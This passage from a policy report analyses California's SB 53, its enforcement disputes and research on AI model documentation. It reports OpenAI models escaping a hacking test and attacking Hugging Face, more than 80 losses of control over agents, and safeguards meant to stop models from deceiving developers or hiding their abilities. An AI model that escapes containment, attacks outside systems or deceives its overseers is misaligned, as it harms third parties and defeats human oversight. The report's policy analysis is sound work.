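A developer must publish the report by the time it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. This deadline is much clearer than the promises that Google and xAI made before 2025. Calling a release "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would probably make no difference, because the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and it would be hard to argue that hundreds of millions of ordinary users were given access mainly for that purpose. xAI's launch of Grok 4.5 without a model card in July 2026 may have broken this rule, if the model was over the computing threshold and xAI had not put the required information elsewhere on its website.

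"Substantially modified" is vaguer, because each large developer decides for itself whether a change is big enough to need a new report, and its framework describes how.

### How a company's own rules become binding

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased weights, and the review of risks before a release or extensive internal use. But the law sets no minimum for any of them. For example, a developer must explain how it uses outside testers, but it can choose how many to use and how much time to give them.

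*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early but may leave the public exposed if they wait. Because companies have much of the technical knowledge, California lets them design their own practices, but it makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies a role in verifying it. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better laws.

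The verification is the weaker half. SB 53 itself gives officials no power to test a model or demand its source code, as the EU's AI Office can. The state mainly gets information in three ways:

- Large developers send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.
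- Developers report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
- Employees who work on these risks can report dangers or violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate.

The internal-use summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. They give the state some information about internal use before a public launch, but outsiders can't tell how thorough they are.

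The law also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and bans large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

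Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that publishes no report would break the law without facing this fine.

### One broken promise, four versions

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $2 billion promises in its framework to give outside testers ten working days with any model that reaches its threshold for cyberattacks. A rival then announces a launch, and the developer releases its model after giving testers six days.

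| What the company does | Likely position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| States in its report that testers had six days | It broke its framework and could pay up to $1 million |
| States in its report that it followed the framework | It also made a false statement, unless it can show that the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
| Changes the promise to "adequate time" before the release | No violation, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days |
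| Never promised a number of days | No violation, but the report must still summarise the testers' involvement |

Under the 30-day rule, a company could weaken its framework the day before a launch, and users might not find out until the model had been available for four weeks. The company would at least have to defend the change publicly.

The fine is also small. For this company, $1 million is 0.05% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be about $60 million. Repeated violations would cost more, but the main deterrent is probably the embarrassment of a lawsuit.

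A bigger problem is that only precise promises expose a company to penalties. The developer in the example would have been safest promising nothing specific about testers. This gives lawyers a reason to remove the numbers that make a framework useful.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute came five weeks after the law took effect, over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for models with that rating to have safeguards against their own misbehaviour, such as deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

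The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the dispute was about a condition in the model's system card. OpenAI wrote there that the extra safeguards were needed only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this autonomy.

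OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the passage in the card was meant to clarify it. Its tests had not shown long-range autonomy, and experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had agreed. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on proxy tests.

The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

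The critics seem to have the better reading, because OpenAI's version adds a condition to a rule that otherwise depends on the cybersecurity rating. The condition is fairly sensible, since a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to cause serious harm by itself. OpenAI could have written it into the framework and published its reasons, as the law allows.

Ambiguity in the framework may also not fully protect OpenAI. The law exempts misleading statements made in good faith, but it has no good-faith exemption for failing to follow a framework. If a court decided that the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI's honest belief in another reading might excuse misleading statements in the system card but not the model's release.

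No court has ruled on the question. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there appears to have been no public finding or penalty by early December.

### System cards and compliance frameworks

Developers can use a system card or model card as the transparency report if it contains the required information, so they don't need to write a separate document for each release. Much of this information was already common in the longer cards.

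Before 2026, a misleading sentence in a card about severe risks mainly threatened the company's reputation. Now it can lead to a penalty, which should discourage false claims but may also make companies more reluctant to volunteer details that the law doesn't require.

Some companies have written new frameworks because of the law. Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and presented it as the framework that the law requires. It covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control, and the company's response to incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described it as the first such plan from a major developer.

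Anthropic now has two documents on severe risks, the Compliance Framework and its older Responsible Scaling Policy. If only the Compliance Framework counts under SB 53, Anthropic could break a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking the law, unless it misled the public about the risk. This separation could be good because it would let the company set ambitious goals without risking a fine for missing them. But readers have to work out which promises the state can enforce. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework creates a similar problem.

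SB 53 lets companies weaken their safety promises as long as they publish and justify the change. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a warning from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points. SB 53 may not have caused any of these changes.

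### An attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face after escaping from a test of their hacking abilities. The attack may not meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, though it looked like the kind of event the law was meant to bring to the state's attention. The Institute for Law & AI explains that three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

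KQED reports that this exception covers what OpenAI was doing. That isn't obvious, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. The Institute for Law & AI thought it was far from clear whether the company had to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

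Later that month OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against in 2025. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) said tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, but some of the allegations resemble violations of SB 53. Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

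OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The court has not yet tested the allegations, and the suit doesn't settle the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. But the 80 incidents suggest a weakness in the internal-use summaries. SB 53 requires developers to summarize their risk assessments, not to list every loss of control, so a developer could send its summaries on time and still leave the state unaware of most incidents.

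### New York's law and the federal government

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to the California law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline might not have helped with the Hugging Face attack, because New York uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as California and as Illinois's comparable law, SB 315.

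A federal law could override, or pre-empt, all three, and SB 53 states that it doesn't apply where this happens. Congress rejected an early proposal to ban state AI regulation. In late 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed another attempt to do so through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. Anthropic has argued that Congress should override state laws only if it enacts strict federal rules on catastrophic risk, and then only on the subjects those rules cover. Barmann reports that a comprehensive AI bill supported by both OpenAI and Anthropic was still before Congress in mid-November 2026.

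## What studies of many developers' release documents have found

California and the EU now require developers to document new models, but this doesn't guarantee good documents. Researchers have compared documents from many developers, mostly for completeness (whether a document covers the subjects it should). They have less often studied accuracy (whether its statements are true) or effect (whether it changes anyone's decisions or prevents harm). In the power-tool example, the chainsaw model's card was fairly complete, but the 96% refusal rate it listed was for an earlier version. Even a correct figure might not have changed how workshops used the model.

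### Which subjects developers cover

The researchers behind *AI Transparency Atlas*, from December 2025, read the documentation for five leading models and 100 cards on Hugging Face. They compared the subjects they found with the technical documentation list in the EU's AI Act and with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They then divided 100 points among the subjects and gave the most to safety:

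| Section | Points | Items worth most |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25 | Forbidden content, jailbreaks, hallucinations, deception (4 each) |
| Critical risk | 20 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks (5 each) |
| Model details | 15 | Architecture (4) |
| Model data | 15 | Training dataset (7) |
| Intended use | 10 | Main uses (5) |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 | Three items (2 each) |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5 | Hardware, software (2 each) |
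| Risk mitigations | 4 | One item (4) |

A program searched the web for information on each item for 50 models. Three language models then classified each item as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and a majority vote determined the label. The process cost less than $3.

Deception, hallucinations and child safety lost the most points. Each was worth four points per model, so the 50 models could lose at most 200 points on each:

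- deception: 148 ÷ 200 = 74% of the points lost
- hallucinations: 124 ÷ 200 = 62%
- child safety: 116 ÷ 200 = 58%

The 100 Hugging Face cards covered technical subjects much better. More than 90% described the model's architecture and computing needs. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) found a similar imbalance in a smaller study that included ten model cards. Developers emphasised what their models could do and how reliably, and neglected fairness, users' autonomy and explanations of how a model reaches its answers.

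The *Atlas* scores take little effort to produce but are fairly rough. They measure how much a developer wrote about a test, not whether the test was good. The weights are debatable, since a developer with excellent safeguards can earn at most four points for describing them. The paper mentions 23 subsections, but its table lists 36. It does not compare the language models' scores with human ones.

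### Why the documents differ so much

The 100 cards used 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, so a reader who looks under only one heading will often miss it.

*AI Transparency Atlas* attributes this partly to split responsibilities. Engineers concentrate on performance, safety teams on risk and communications staff on public messages, and each group keeps its own records. Developers must also choose among competing formats, including model cards, datasheets, system cards and the forms that new laws require. Good documentation is expensive and can reveal trade secrets, and few outsiders can check it. The paper proposes 20 to 30 standard, machine-readable fields to supplement the existing formats.

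This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by interviewing staff or comparing companies that organise the work differently. It also can't fully account for the large differences between companies, because most big developers have separate teams and face the same confusing choice of formats. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives more weight to how much each company cares about transparency.

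### Three rounds of the Transparency Index

In 2025, 34 of the Index's 100 yes-or-no questions covered the resources used to build a model, 30 covered the model itself and 36 covered its distribution and use. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points.

| Round | Companies | Average score | Top score | Source of the answers |
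|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers collected public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled the other six |

The drop from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline in openness. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, many became stricter, and the set of companies changed. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30%. Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. Some of the decline in openness was real, though. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

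Companies were most secretive about resources such as training data and computing power, where they averaged 9.2 points out of 34. Their answers about testing were uneven:

- 12 of the 13 published tests of what their models could do.
- Four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release.
- Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.
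- One, IBM, published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.
- None adequately disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test questions, which can inflate scores.

Good capability results help to sell a model, while evidence of risk can be used in a lawsuit, so the imbalance is not surprising.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in any round, and earned every point for resources. This shows that a company can answer these questions, though other companies might lose more by doing so. IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, so it probably had fewer valuable secrets to protect than the developer of a leading model. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the Index partly measures how much effort companies put into answering it.

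xAI tied for last place with 14 points, yet *AI Transparency Atlas* put it at about 80%. The Index judged Grok 3, xAI's main model in May 2025, before the company published its Grok 4 card. The *Atlas* researchers worked later in the year and reviewed the card for Grok 4.1. Their scheme also gives 45 of its 100 points to safety tests and critical risks, the main subjects of xAI's cards, whereas much of the Index concerns data, computing power and use. Both scores could therefore be fair, and neither measures how safe xAI's models are.

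### What developers told the OECD

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a voluntary questionnaire based on the G7's Hiroshima AI Process code of conduct, which Google accepted in 2023. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives a total of 25 reports for the first round, which began in February 2025. The abstract of the analysis *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) gives the number of organisations as 20.

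The answers are self-descriptions. They show what an organisation wants to tell the public about its process, not whether staff follow it.

The OECD (2025) reported in its summary of the analysis that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help staff understand a model's behaviour. The respondents included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as advisory, research and educational institutions.

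ABEJA's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is an example of a smaller developer's answers. The Japanese company, which has openly published a language model, submitted them in November 2025, after the OECD's analysis.

| Subject | ABEJA's answer | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | Staff must consult the legal team, which assesses the risks and sets safeguards | Whether the team has ever stopped a project |
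| Before release | The model must pass predefined tests | Which tests, and what counts as passing |
| After a poor result | The company takes action, such as retraining the model | How often this has happened |
| Outside experts | An advisory council gave its opinion before development | Whether any outsider tested the finished model |
| Public documents | The company publishes information at release and updates it when necessary | The results of the safety tests |

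As described, ABEJA's release requirement is stricter than Microsoft's, which lets some products launch despite a missed target. But ABEJA's description doesn't show whether its tests are demanding or trivial. Asked in the questionnaire whether it tests in secure environments, the company answered that it depends, but that it always tests before release. In a later pilot, OpenAI gave more specific answers about outside testing and named models that outsiders had tested. Two companies are too few to show that company size explains the difference.

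Version 2.0 of the questionnaire, from May 2026, is also open to organisations that deploy or provide AI made by others. Organisations can report at any time, and the next analysis will cover reports received by 1 September 2026. *Unmitigated?* (2026) considers this version an improvement but objects that it doesn't ask which risks an organisation faces or which safeguard addresses which risk, so an organisation could complete it without naming any risks.

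That study also found that 71 of the world's 100 largest companies reported some safeguards but rarely linked them to a particular risk. Five of the 13 AI developers in the Transparency Index made that link. The OECD could close much of this gap with a two-column table of risks and safeguards, which would also make vague answers easier to spot.

### How well reports describe dangerous-capability tests

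A company can get credit for publishing a test even if an expert couldn't judge the result from what it published. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading.

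| Category | What the report should include |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger being tested, the result that would cause concern, and a sample question and answer |
| Design and grading | The number and type of questions, how graders scored them, and how far graders agreed |
| Getting the best from the model | The exact version, which safeguards were on, and the prompts and tools used |
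| Results | Average or best scores, margins of error, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How human experts did, or another reference point and why it is suitable |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, any disagreements, and how long staff had to study the results before release |

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM criteria to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers usually scored each test separately, all three settled disagreements, and the companies could object. McCaslin had led the work on STREAM, so the scorers were not fully independent of the standard.

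The reports at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test, at most 11 of 23 for any Opus 4 test, and at most 5 of 19 for any Gemini test. All of the reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. For example, none gave a sample question, a full account of how testers got the best performance from the model, or a concrete result that would overturn the company's conclusion.

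These omissions can change what a reader concludes. On a virology test, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its older model o1, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

Google compared Gemini only with older Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One comparison favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test. Even so, readers who saw only Google's chart would have had little idea that the model's scores were comparable to experts'.

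Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, so typical reports were probably worse. The companies wrote all three before STREAM existed, so the results can't show whether the standard improves reporting.

Official rules gave companies little reason to describe testing conditions. *Audit Cards* (2025) found only 2 of 21 cases in which a governance framework required or recommended that evaluation reports disclose the resources and access given to testers. The study used a draft of the EU's Code of Practice, and the final version calls for more disclosure.

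### What product teams look for

Firms that build on other companies' models need different information. Patel, Boucher and colleagues (2024), in *A State-of-the-practice Release-readiness Checklist for Generative AI-based Software Products*, collected 65 blog posts, talks and similar sources from 44 organisations, published up to September 2023. They found 31 challenges and turned them into a checklist. Its items include:

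- testing for wrong or inconsistent answers, the most frequently mentioned challenge
- protecting the product against hostile instructions from users
- detecting and hiding personal information
- keeping the product fast and affordable
- attacking the product before release and comparing versions with real users
- testing every prompt again when the underlying model changes

The checklist recommends methods but sets no pass marks and does not specify who signs off. Patel and colleagues counted how often organisations mentioned a challenge, which may differ from how often they faced it. The list also predates most of today's agents.

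Advice about prompts still matters because instructions that work with one model may fail with its successor. A product team therefore needs to know when its supplier will change or retire a version. A long report on biological weapons would not help a team deal with such a failure. The 2025 Transparency Index found that six of the 13 companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, disclosed no rules for changing or retiring versions.

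### Whether the reported results are accurate

Few studies have checked whether the claims in release documents are true. Many of the known errors became public because a company corrected its own document, as OpenAI did with the health scores in its GPT-6 Astra card.

Repeating a test to check a model's score usually requires details that developers leave out. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined public results for 5,816 models. Of 50,461 combinations of model, test and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer or how much randomness the tester allowed. For 180 pairs of model and test, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

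The study also compared scores from different testers, but only 1.8% of pairs of model and test had results from more than one party. Of these, 7.2% showed a gap above the study's 5% threshold. In a narrower comparison of 181 sets of results from different organisations, 51.9% did. The share with a gap that large therefore depends heavily on which results the researchers compare.

A gap between scores also doesn't prove that anyone reported a false one. Honest testers may get different scores because they use different prompts or settings, and the threshold doesn't account for chance. The study measured agreement between scores, which is only part of accuracy. It can't show whether a company described its safeguards correctly or reported all of its unfavourable results.

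### Whether documentation changes decisions

According to Winecoff and Bogen, documentation could inform users about risks, help teams work together, make developers think about ethics, and encourage better development and oversight. The studies they reviewed found obstacles to all of these benefits, including too little time, poor communication between teams, and staff who lacked the power to act on a concern. Winecoff and Bogen concluded that these obstacles often prevent the benefits.

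Winecoff and Bogen's review covers both proposals and evidence, but only eight of the 37 proposed formats came with evidence about their use. Some of that evidence came from testing whether people could complete a format, which doesn't show that the finished document changes a decision. Winecoff and Bogen chose studies for their relevance instead of collecting every study that met fixed criteria, and they left documentation for general-purpose models to future research.

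There is better evidence that outside scrutiny makes companies disclose more. In the 2024 Transparency Index, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 questions each, and some set up internal processes for answering them. In 2025 the Index again prompted new disclosures, including about how companies protect model weights from theft. But a company can publish more without changing how it tests or releases a model.

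Organisations that answered the OECD's questionnaire also reported better coordination and stronger internal skills, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. These benefits are plausible, since staff from several teams have to agree on the answers, but the evidence comes from volunteers describing their own experience. The download experiment with Hugging Face model cards was a more rigorous test, but its results were mixed and it measured popularity rather than safety.

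None of these newer studies measured whether better documents stopped a bad launch or reduced harm. A company could test the effect on decisions fairly easily. It could give 40 managers a file on the same model, which has a known fault, using a short form for half of them and a full form for the rest, and compare how many in each group approve the launch. Harm would be much harder to study, because serious incidents are rare and companies that write good documents probably take more care in other ways too.
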